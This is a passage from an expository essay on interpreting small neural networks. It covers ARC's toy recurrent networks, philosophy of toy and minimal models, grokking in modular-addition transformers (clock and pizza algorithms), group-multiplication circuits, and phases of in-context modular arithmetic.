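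Both are recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They take one number at a time and update the values of a small set of neurons at each step, setting negative values to zero. A network with *d* neurons that processes *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *dn* parameters, so 4 neurons and 3 numbers give 32 parameters, and 16 neurons and 10 numbers give 432.

Under ARC's demanding standard for explanation, a researcher must be able to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as close as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. For full understanding, ARC also counts, in bits, every surprising fact the researcher has to check and any surprise that the explanation leaves. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to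 select the network.

In the simplest case, a network with 2 neurons and 10 parameters finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is nearly trivial because that is just the smaller one. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, each with its own simple linear function, and checked the regions one by one. This predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, and the checks came to around 40 bits. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to limit the number of checks.

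Such checking is infeasible for the 432-parameter network, because each of its 16 neurons can be on or off at each of 10 steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. ARC looked for features instead. It found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and that several others compute the largest number with a particular position left out. These features are useful because the second-largest number is the maximum of the numbers left after removing the largest. ARC used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones, and most of the 11 neurons it had not explained have dense connections to the others.

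This result could be judged less harshly on Vaintrob's view that an explanation need only hold at a stated precision. "The network uses maxima with one position left out" may well be true at a coarse precision, but ARC hasn't been able to turn its partial account into an adequate estimate of accuracy, so nobody can say what that precision is. The hand-built network doesn't settle the question either, because it shows a good way to do the task rather than how the trained network does it.

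A network with more parameters can even be easier to analyse than one with fewer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat random sampling for wide perceptron networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input. This probably works because many small random contributions average out, whereas training gives individual weights specific functions. ARC's earlier post *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained two-layer networks, but the 432-parameter case shows how much harder training can make a network to analyse.

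### What a model may leave out

Biologists faced a related problem much earlier. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagined a model of an ecosystem that left nothing out, with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations. He objected that nobody could measure all its parameters or solve its equations, and that even a solution would have no meaning for us. Interpretability researchers don't have the first two problems, since they know every weight and can run the network. The objection about meaning still stands, and AlgZoo suggests that it can apply to a network with as few as 432 parameters.

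Levins argued that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made exact predictions for particular cases. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of a difference, such as whether one species would have a broader niche than another. By this scheme, researchers who use arithmetic toy models give up realism. When the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober later treated the three strategies as a classification of models, Levins replied that his point was the trade-offs, and that he had also mentioned manageability and understandability as criteria. These two criteria are similar to Vaintrob's demand that researchers be able to find and interpret the mechanism.

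Levins and Vaintrob differ over how much a single model can do. Vaintrob says that the toy model of He and colleagues balances all of his requirements perfectly. Levins thought that the demands were irreconcilable and that a satisfactory theory was usually a cluster of models. One of his examples shows the danger of relying on one. The standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = r × x × (C − x) / C

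where *x* is the population, *r* its growth rate and *C* the number that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from models of this kind that faster-growing species have smaller average populations. But if we subtract a term *p* × *x* for outside predators, the population settles at C × (1 − p/r), which is larger for faster growers. With p = 0.2, a growth rate of 0.4 gives half of *C* and a rate of 0.8 gives three-quarters. One small addition reverses the conclusion.

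Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that made different simplifications, and to trust only the results that all of them shared. For the arithmetic design above, this would mean repeating the experiment with a recurrent network or a different family of hidden rules. Varying only the modulus would be a weaker check, because the models would share nearly all their simplifications.

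Another way to justify a toy model is to show that the details it leaves out don't matter, as the Ising model of a magnet suggests. The Ising model also illustrates the tests for size. A single row of atoms has no magnetism at any temperature above zero, because its coupling weakens at larger scales, but a square grid becomes magnetic once the coupling exceeds about 0.44. One dimension is therefore too few for studying this transition. The transition is perfectly sharp only on an infinite grid, so physicists simulate increasingly large grids and watch it become steeper. The blog post *Toy model story* points out that the model is simple to state, but an analytic description of its transition takes dozens of pages of mathematics.

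The figure of 0.44 depends on the shape of the grid and is of no use for real magnets, but other results carry over. Just below the critical temperature, magnetization in the three-dimensional Ising model is proportional to the distance from that temperature raised to a power of about 0.33. Fluids show the same power near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Physicists say such systems belong to the same universality class, meaning that they behave alike at large scales despite differences in their make-up.

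Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, build a theory of explanation on cases like this. They argue that a minimal model explains a real system because there is an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour, not because the systems have features in common. This supports Vaintrob's interest in asymptotic behaviour. It also suggests a stricter version of his demand for representativeness, in which the toy model and the large model should belong to the same universality class. Nobody has established such classes for trained networks, although Greenspan and colleagues roughly hope to do so through their work on renormalization.

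Philosophers dispute the theory itself. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, argues that it may reduce to the view it rejects, that models explain through features they share with their targets. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalization can't by itself show why the other details are irrelevant.

Minimal models pose a more direct problem for interpretability. Batterman and Rice value them because very different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern, but interpretability researchers want to know the mechanism. The 30 parity networks all reached the same accuracy with circuits of different sizes. A researcher could use any of them to predict the accuracy of the others, but not to find which neurons compute parity, because that depends on the differences a minimal model leaves out. A toy model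 can therefore be an excellent minimal model, for instance of how error falls with network size, and still fail Vaintrob's demand that it distinguish the mechanism from its alternatives.

### What a toy model can explain

How much a toy model explains may depend on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call models that do "embedded" and the rest "autonomous". A model with only the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newton's mechanics. They argue that, under certain conditions, an embedded model shows how a phenomenon actually comes about. Newton's theory also lets us calculate how much the missing planets would change the orbit.

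Reutlinger and his coauthors use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as their main example of an autonomous model. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. Starting from a random arrangement, the grid soon separates into blocks of one colour. This shows that segregation can arise among people who would be content to live in mixed areas, but not that segregation in Chicago arose this way. Reutlinger and his coauthors think some autonomous models are best read as explaining only how something could happen.

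Toy neural networks seem to be autonomous on this account, because no well-confirmed theory predicts what a trained network will learn. This fits Vaintrob's cautious wording, "potentially representative", and limits what a researcher should claim from a toy model alone. But interpretability researchers have one advantage over Schelling. A toy transformer has the same kinds of parts as a large one and learns by the same kind of training, and researchers can look for the toy model's mechanism inside the large one. They can therefore test by experiment whether a mechanism that possibly explains the large model's behavior actually does.

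Some philosophers are more favorable to toy models. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, provided we don't require accurate models to resemble their targets. In his view, toy models differ from complex ones by trading precision for generality. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, notes that some toy models can help people understand theoretical concepts without representing their target at all.

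Representativeness also matters less when the toy model's purpose is to test a method. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on toy models in neuroscience, describes a network with a single hidden neuron. Researchers used it to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives a false picture of how a network works. They developed a way to silence combinations instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. If a method fails where researchers know the right answer, there is little reason to expect it to work where they don't. Success on a toy model is much weaker evidence, because a large model may contain difficulties that the small one lacks.

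Open Philanthropy's criteria for funding work on toy models also vary with the purpose. Applicants who wanted to explain something puzzling in large language models had to name the phenomenon and say why it was important to understand. Those who wanted to reverse-engineer a toy model had to choose one that was tractable and likely to teach researchers something new about the insides of networks. These two requirements match Vaintrob's balance between simplicity and expressive power. Relevance to large language models was only a "nice-to-have", though Open Philanthropy wanted projects about a particular phenomenon to connect to such models eventually. The criteria don't mention how large or small the numbers in a model should be.

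The funder also shared Levins's worry about relying on a single model. It said that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a small network that does modular addition had given the field a concrete example of successful interpretability and a valuable test bed for its techniques. But it thought researchers might overfit to that network and similar ones, and it offered to pay for a wider range of reverse-engineered models.

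## What did modular addition show about separating mechanisms?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studies the network that Open Philanthropy feared researchers might overfit to. It is a one-block transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on a random 30% of them. It soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when it climbed to nearly 100%. This became the standard example of grokking. It is also a natural test of separation, because the same weights held a memorizing mechanism and a general one at different times and, for a while, both at once.

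### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the general mechanism from the network's weights and activations. In outline, the network places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around several circles and, on each circle, adds the angles of the two input numbers. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/p of a turn past the one before, so the number a has the angle 2πka/p.

The network's embedding, which is the list of activations each symbol starts with, holds the cosine and sine of these angles. The attention and the perceptron then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

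cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here x and y are the angles of a and b, so the results are the cosine and sine of the angle of a + b. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, which means that sums wrap round at p without any extra step. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This comes from a third identity, cos(s − z) = cos s cos z + sin s sin z, where s is the angle of the sum and z the angle of the candidate. Each candidate's angle is fixed, so the output weights can store its cosine and sine, and the last step only has to multiply by weights and add. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. The network sums each candidate's scores across all its frequencies to get the logits.

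For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further around the circle than the last, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. These angles add to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the angle of 1. Here are the scores at all three possible frequencies.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | First two added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
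| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but with only one, the correct answer scores just 0.38 higher than the next-best candidate. The gap grows to 1.6 with two frequencies and 3.5 with three. This is because the circles order the numbers differently, so a wrong candidate that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another.

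Using several frequencies matters much more when the modulus is 113, because a single frequency scores the right answer only 0.0015 above the highest-scoring wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which differs from it by 16, scores 2.59. That lead of 2.41 is more than a thousand times larger than the lead from a single frequency.

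There was good evidence that the network relied on these five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and using this sum in place of the real logits reduced the test loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was slightly harming its performance.

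### Two losses for two mechanisms

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure the two mechanisms separately in copies of the network saved during training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the logits that belong to the general mechanism at the five frequencies, plus a constant, and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. A table of memorized answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect it, whereas the general mechanism should stop working.

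| Phase | Passes through the training set | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network shifted from answering the training sums by memorization to answering them with the general method, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Its performance on unseen sums improved suddenly only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorized material, which had presumably been interfering with the general mechanism's answers. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the networks did not grok.

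The modular addition result is probably the clearest demonstration that separating two mechanisms can reveal something that a single measurement misses. Nanda and colleagues sorted the network's output by frequency, not by complexity as Vaintrob later proposed, though the two happen to coincide here. They also needed the finished network's frequencies to do this, so they could not have used the method to predict this network's grokking.

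Later work complicates the idea of a separate memorizing mechanism. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, Jianliang He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer perceptron networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron starts training with a random mixture of frequencies. These grow in parallel, and the one that starts out larger and better aligned between the neuron's input and output weights eventually dominates. This process is already under way while the network is memorizing, and the other frequencies supply the irregularities that let it fit the training sums. Weight decay then prunes those frequencies. On this account, memorization is an impure version of the general solution, made from the same neurons rather than stored separately as a table.

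The same networks first memorized training pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Meanwhile, their accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero. Once they had memorized the whole training set, they could also answer an unseen sum if its reverse was in the training data, but no other unseen sums. This is the shortcut imagined earlier for the twelve-hour clock, and it covers roughly three-quarters of the test set because three-quarters of all pairs were in the training set.

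The two accounts also differ on how the size of the weights changed. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights shrank overall while the general circuit was forming, and took this as a sign that weight decay was driving the change. In the networks of Jianliang He and colleagues, the weights kept growing through the first stage of generalization, and weight decay became the main force only in a second, slower stage. The architectures, share of training data and strength of weight decay all differed, so both accounts could be right about their own networks.

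Another approach is to build a network with less room for memorization from the start. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) takes Nanda and colleagues' task, with the same modulus and the same 30% of pairs, and either bounds the geometry of the network's activations or forces the network to treat the two inputs interchangeably. The paper predicted that such networks would skip the long memorization phase. This kind of separation requires knowing the form of the general solution beforehand, which researchers know for modular addition but seldom for other tasks.

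### Clocks and pizzas

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the network produced a different algorithm. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and they concluded that it added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method they called the clock algorithm. The other had its attention fixed to give the two inputs equal weight. The identities above require multiplying a cosine of a by a cosine of b, which ordinary attention can help to do but fixed attention cannot.

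The second network took the average of the two points on the circle instead. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Every sum has its own line through the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of thin, opposite slices it falls in, hence the name "pizza". This requires an absolute value but no multiplication, and the perceptron's non-linear function can easily compute the absolute value.

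The method has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the pizza scores shows the same problem:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre, and it falls almost to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite. The second factor is the clock's score.

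Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. They cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%. They also defined a score called distance irrelevance, roughly the share of the variation in the correct answer's logit that doesn't depend on the gap between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. As they varied network width and attention strength, networks switched quite abruptly from one type to the other. Some networks contained several imperfect pizzas at once or used no circles at all.

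### Why adding scores beats voting

Vaintrob uses pizza networks to explain how unreliable circuits can combine into a reliable one. He compares the circuits to consultants who vote on the answer. Each circuit gets about a third of inputs wrong, in a way that looks random, and the network adds up their logits.

A simple majority vote would not be accurate enough. If the circuits erred independently, a vote among three would be correct 74.1% of the time, and a vote among nine 85.5% of the time. The networks Vaintrob describes have between three and ten circuits, and their accuracy is close to 100%.

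Summing logits works better than taking a majority vote partly because a circuit's scores shrink when it provides little information about the answer. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. When its two inputs differ by 26, they are almost opposite each other on the circle of frequency 17, so that circuit's scores shrink to about 3% of full strength. The inputs are further from opposite on the other two circles, where the scores stay at about 53% and 34%. A majority vote would count the frequency-17 circuit equally with the others, but it has almost no influence on the sum.

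Under the formula, every circuit gives the right answer a positive score, while a given wrong answer gets positive scores from some circuits and negative scores from others, which partly cancel. The right answer can therefore have the highest total even if most circuits don't score it highest. Once it leads consistently, the network can scale up all its logits until even a modest lead gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

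Vaintrob's figure of one-third is best treated as an illustration. In the pizza formula, the weakening factor is the same for every candidate answer, so it cannot change which one ranks first. With an odd modulus the factor is never exactly zero, so a perfectly precise pizza circuit would always rank the right answer first, even if the margin were tiny. The errors must therefore come from the imprecision of real circuits, which were less accurate than Vaintrob supposes. With one circle, Zhong and colleagues' network was right on only 32.8% of inputs. Three independent circuits with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 25% of the time, yet with three circles the network was right on 91.4% of inputs. These results support summing more strongly than Vaintrob's example does.

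Jianliang He and colleagues later worked out the sum exactly for an idealized network with every frequency present and its neurons spread evenly around each circle. Most of the noise in the neurons' outputs cancels. Up to a constant multiple, a candidate's total is −1, plus p/2 if it equals a + b, plus p/4 if it equals 2a, plus another p/4 if it equals 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer 8 gets 10.5, the false peaks at 6 and 10 get 4.75, and everything else gets −1. The false peaks are left over from the problem with opposite inputs, and they remain even when the network uses every frequency.

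### From adding to shuffling

The numbers on a clock form a group under addition, meaning a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its elements. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use one algorithm for all such groups, with the clock as a special case.

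Their algorithm relies on representations, which assign each element a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c. The score for c would be the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. On a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice Nanda and colleagues' score.

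In a network trained on the five-card shuffles, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest reduced the test loss. Chughtai and colleagues also examined universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Their networks all seemed to use the general algorithm, but networks with different random starting weights varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. They concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, in which networks share the principle but not the particular circuits.

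*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same task and architecture but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Instead, nearly all neurons sorted the shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that send the last card to the second place".

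One of their neurons checks whether two shuffles in a row bring the last card to the front. This happens only if the first shuffle sends the last card to some place and the second shuffle moves the card in that place to the front. The neuron adds two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of the five places the first shuffle sends the last card to. The second depends on which place the second shuffle brings to the front, and is the negative of that place's number. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, so a nonzero total rules this outcome out. There are 25 such checks, one for each combination of card and final place, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

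The two theories make similar predictions about the logits. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets two shuffles share correlates with the traces, so the earlier evidence fits either theory. They altered the networks to decide between the theories. A neuron that turns negative totals into zero misses half the mismatches, so the coset theory predicts that an absolute value would work better. When they made this substitution in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one shuffle reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. They advised treating proposed mechanisms as "theories until they have been thoroughly tested". Researchers still use their setup. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for instance, adds harder tasks such as working out aba⁻¹.

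Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In their networks, the matrices act on a small fixed set of vectors by rearranging them. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw representations and Stander and colleagues saw cosets.

Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test: a correct explanation should help to prove that the network is accurate, with less work than running every input. They wrote a program that builds an idealized network from the explanation, calculates how far ahead the right answer is, and checks that the real network never differs from the ideal one by enough to lose that lead. The program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles. They could get no useful guarantee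 from the two earlier explanations alone, so their own is clearly better by this measure, though its guarantee fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks, pizzas and cosets are all versions of one procedure. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

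A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie near each other on one of the network's circles. A neuron becomes active when the answer lies in a certain arc of its circle. Since each circle orders the numbers differently, arcs from several circles have few numbers in common, and the answer is the number that falls within the most arcs.

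This theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose we want a probability of at least ρ that the right answer beats every rival by more than a fraction δ of the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that for a modulus n, it is enough to pick m frequencies at random, where

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 113 needs six frequencies, and a modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine. In their experiments with perceptron networks and transformers, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in perceptron networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every possible frequency. This explains why Jianliang He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies in their networks while Nanda and colleagues found five of 56.

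The unification works by describing the networks more abstractly, which loses detail. "Find the number that several approximate cosets share" applies equally to clocks and pizzas, so we can't use it to predict which inputs will be difficult for a particular network, as we can with the pizza formula. Whether clocks and pizzas are "the same algorithm" depends on which of Marr's levels one has in mind and how finely one divides it.

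In December 2025, the same researchers and two others went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They recorded the values entering all the neurons of one frequency, for every pair of inputs, and looked at the shape these values formed. If the attention had already added the angles, only the sum would matter and the points would form a circle. If it had averaged the inputs, as in a pizza, the points would fill a disc. In the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found a disc almost identical to that of the pizza network. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in both. Only a perceptron network that received its inputs side by side, without adding them, gave a different shape, the surface of a doughnut.

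It may still be too early to reject the clock account. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined networks that add modulo 31 and found distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, even closer to the clock end of the scale than Zhong and colleagues' example. Adding pizza-shaped terms to a clock description of these networks barely improved the fit. This result may be compatible with that of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who looked at what enters the first layer of neurons, whereas distance irrelevance describes the final logits. A network could begin by averaging its inputs, as a pizza does, and still produce logits that look like a clock's. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of a + b after the neurons' non-linear function, so that part of their account could also be correct.

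### What the reinterpretations left alone

All the accounts of modular addition agree that neurons work mostly at single frequencies and that the network adds up scores that peak at a + b. They disagree about how the network gets from two separate inputs to those scores, and about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms.

Restricted and excluded loss depend only on the part of the explanation that everyone accepts. A researcher can remove frequency 42 from the logits without knowing whether the network multiplies cosines or averages points. The separation of the two mechanisms has therefore held up better than the explanation of the general one. This is encouraging for Vaintrob's proposal, which also aims to isolate a mechanism before anyone has fully explained it.

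His other demand, that researchers state how precise an explanation is, would have settled only some of these disputes. The clock formula accounts for about 75% of the variance in a pizza circuit's logits, so someone satisfied with a rough fit could have accepted the wrong formula, and a stricter standard would have exposed the mistake. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found a similar overlap in artificial data, where each formula's building blocks captured 81% of the variance in the other's scores. Greater precision would not have settled the dispute over card shuffles, because both theories predicted the pattern of the logits. Researchers had to change the network's internal workings to tell which theory was right, and degrading the network by adding noise to its weights would not have been enough.

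These disagreements arose in nearly ideal conditions, since researchers knew the mathematics of the task, could run every input and could retrain the network at will. They have none of these advantages when studying mechanisms in large models, some of which do similar arithmetic. A single account that fits such a mechanism well therefore deserves less confidence than Nanda and colleagues' account did in 2023.

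Modular addition was an easy case for separating mechanisms by complexity. Memorizing 3,830 answers modulo 113 takes about 26,000 bits, while choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22, plus the bits needed to describe the trigonometry. Almost the only structure of intermediate complexity is the fact that a + b equals b + a. The in-context version of the task, which Vaintrob praised for its partly generalizing solutions, has more intermediate structure.

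## How did in-context modular arithmetic separate partial from full generalization?

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), which reports the experiment that Vaintrob praised, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic in which the rule changes from one sequence to the next, unlike in ordinary modular addition. The network has to work out the rule from examples before it can apply it. (The first author is Tianyu He, not the Jianliang He who studied addition modulo 23.) A network may generalize only partially, either by handling new questions but no new rules, or by handling new rules but only for some of the questions.

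### A hidden rule and a shortcut

Each sequence follows a rule of the form

z = a × x + b × y (modulo p)

The latent task (a, b) stays the same throughout a sequence but never appears in it. The network reads up to 32 examples in turn, each consisting of x, y and z, and has to predict each z. In the main experiments p is 29, which gives 841 possible latent tasks and 841 possible questions (x, y).

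Suppose p = 5 and a sequence shows that (1, 2) gives 3 and (2, 1) gives 2. Then a + 2b = 3 and 2a + b = 2. Doubling the first equation gives 2a + 4b = 1, because 6 is 1 modulo 5. Subtracting the second equation leaves 3b = 4, so b = 3 and a = 2.

Now the network has to answer (2, 4). The rule gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 16, which is 1 modulo 5. The network can also find this answer without knowing a or b. The question (2, 4) is twice the example (1, 2), so its answer must be twice 3, which is also 1 modulo 5. He et al. call this method Ratio Matching because it works whenever the ratio of y to x is the same in the question as in one of the examples.

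Ratio Matching can't answer (1, 1), which isn't a multiple of either example, so the network has to add examples together. Twice (1, 2) plus twice (2, 1) is (6, 6), which is (1, 1) modulo 5, so the answer is 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10, or 0. This method, called Modular Regression, can answer every question once the sequence contains two examples that aren't multiples of each other.

Apart from (0, 0), the questions fall into p + 1 families of multiples, and Ratio Matching can answer only questions from families that have already appeared. The table shows the average share of questions each method can answer after a given number of random examples, excluding lucky guesses.

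| Examples seen | Ratio Matching, p = 5 | Ratio Matching, p = 29 | Modular Regression, p = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 7% | 97% |
| 10 | 84% | 29% | nearly 100% |
| 31 | over 99% | 65% | nearly 100% |

### Four phases

He et al. varied the number of latent tasks in training, the share of the 841 questions used in training, and the depth of the network (two, four or six transformer blocks). They then tested the networks on trained and new tasks, using trained and new questions. With 75% accuracy as the threshold for success, they found four phases. In all four, the network succeeds on trained tasks with trained questions.

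| Phase | Trained tasks, new questions | New tasks, trained questions | New tasks, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | fails | fails | fails |
| In-distribution generalization | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

A six-block network's ability to handle new tasks depended mostly on how many tasks it had trained on. This ability appeared at around 256 tasks, about 30% of the total. As the ability grew, accuracy on the training data fell, which suggests that the networks were replacing a list of stored tasks with a method that works on any task. In two-block networks, training accuracy fell drastically. These networks also went straight from memorization to out-of-distribution generalization, without the phase in between.

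A network that has memorized a list of 256 tasks can use the examples to find the right one. But if the true task is not in the list, about nine wrong tasks in the list still fit the first example. This probably explains why, in networks that memorized, loss on new tasks surged after a single example. The surge was smaller in shallower networks, and with 512 training tasks it did not occur at any of the three depths.

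In the experiments, the smallest network that generalized to new tasks had two blocks. The paper does not prove that one block could never be enough.

Deeper networks could lose the ability to generalize as training continued. In six-block networks with 256 training tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose, then largely faded by the end. The authors suspect that memorizing circuits compete with generalizing ones, and that the memorizing circuits develop more slowly but eventually dominate. This is the reverse of grokking. Keeping the generalizing solution requires stopping training early. The main text describes four-block networks as free of this problem, but training curves in the appendix show that they can have it too, and that it goes away with more training tasks or more questions.

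The phase diagrams use early stopping and the best of three training runs, so they show what these networks can achieve. A typical network may do worse at the end of training.

### Rescaling and combining

Testing each network on every possible question, with the examples held fixed, showed which method it used. With one example, networks of two and four blocks correctly answered the questions that Ratio Matching can answer. With about ten examples, the four-block network also answered questions that Ratio Matching can't, and its accuracy on new tasks was nearly perfect. The two-block network still relied on Ratio Matching and was less accurate.

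The four-block network thus changes its method within a sequence. A researcher can study its partial strategy by giving it few examples and its full strategy by giving it many. This separates the two mechanisms without degrading the network, but it only works when the amount of context determines which mechanism is active.

The two networks in this comparison differed in training as well as depth. The four-block network had trained on 80% of the questions and the two-block network on 60%, and its training batches were one and a half times as large. The authors attribute the difference in method to the two-block network's limited capacity. That is plausible, since shallower networks also did worse in the phase diagrams, but a cleaner test would change only the depth.

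### The evidence for each circuit

Both methods require multiplication, which the networks appear to handle with logarithms. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, after which they repeat. We can therefore give these numbers the logarithms 1, 2, 3 and 0, and place them in that order around a circle with four positions. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, which is a rotation. The ratio of y to x is the difference between their logarithms. This difference is 1 for both (1, 2) and (2, 4), so their ratios match, but it is 0 for (1, 1). A position on the circle represents a number's logarithm here, rather than the number itself as in the previous section's networks.

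He and colleagues found such a dial, with 28 positions, in a two-block network. One attention head in the first block attends only to the current number and the two before it, the span of one example. They recorded this head's output for all 841 questions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The outputs, plotted along the top two directions, formed a large circle made of smaller circles, ordered by the logarithms of x and y, with zero in the middle. The pattern was the same for every latent task, as expected of a step that only encodes numbers.

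A head in the second block attends to earlier examples. Its outputs also form circles, but their arrangement depends on the latent task and the examples shown, so this head seems to carry information about the rule. The corresponding patterns were much less regular in networks trained on too few tasks to generalize.

The evidence for division comes from the multilayer perceptrons. A comparison of a network's activations for every pair of questions, about 707,000 pairs, showed high similarity between questions with the same ratio of y to x. In the four-block network, this pattern appears in the third block. In the fourth block, the activations after two examples are nearly identical for all questions except those whose ratio matches an example. After more examples, they group the questions by the value of a × x + b × y.

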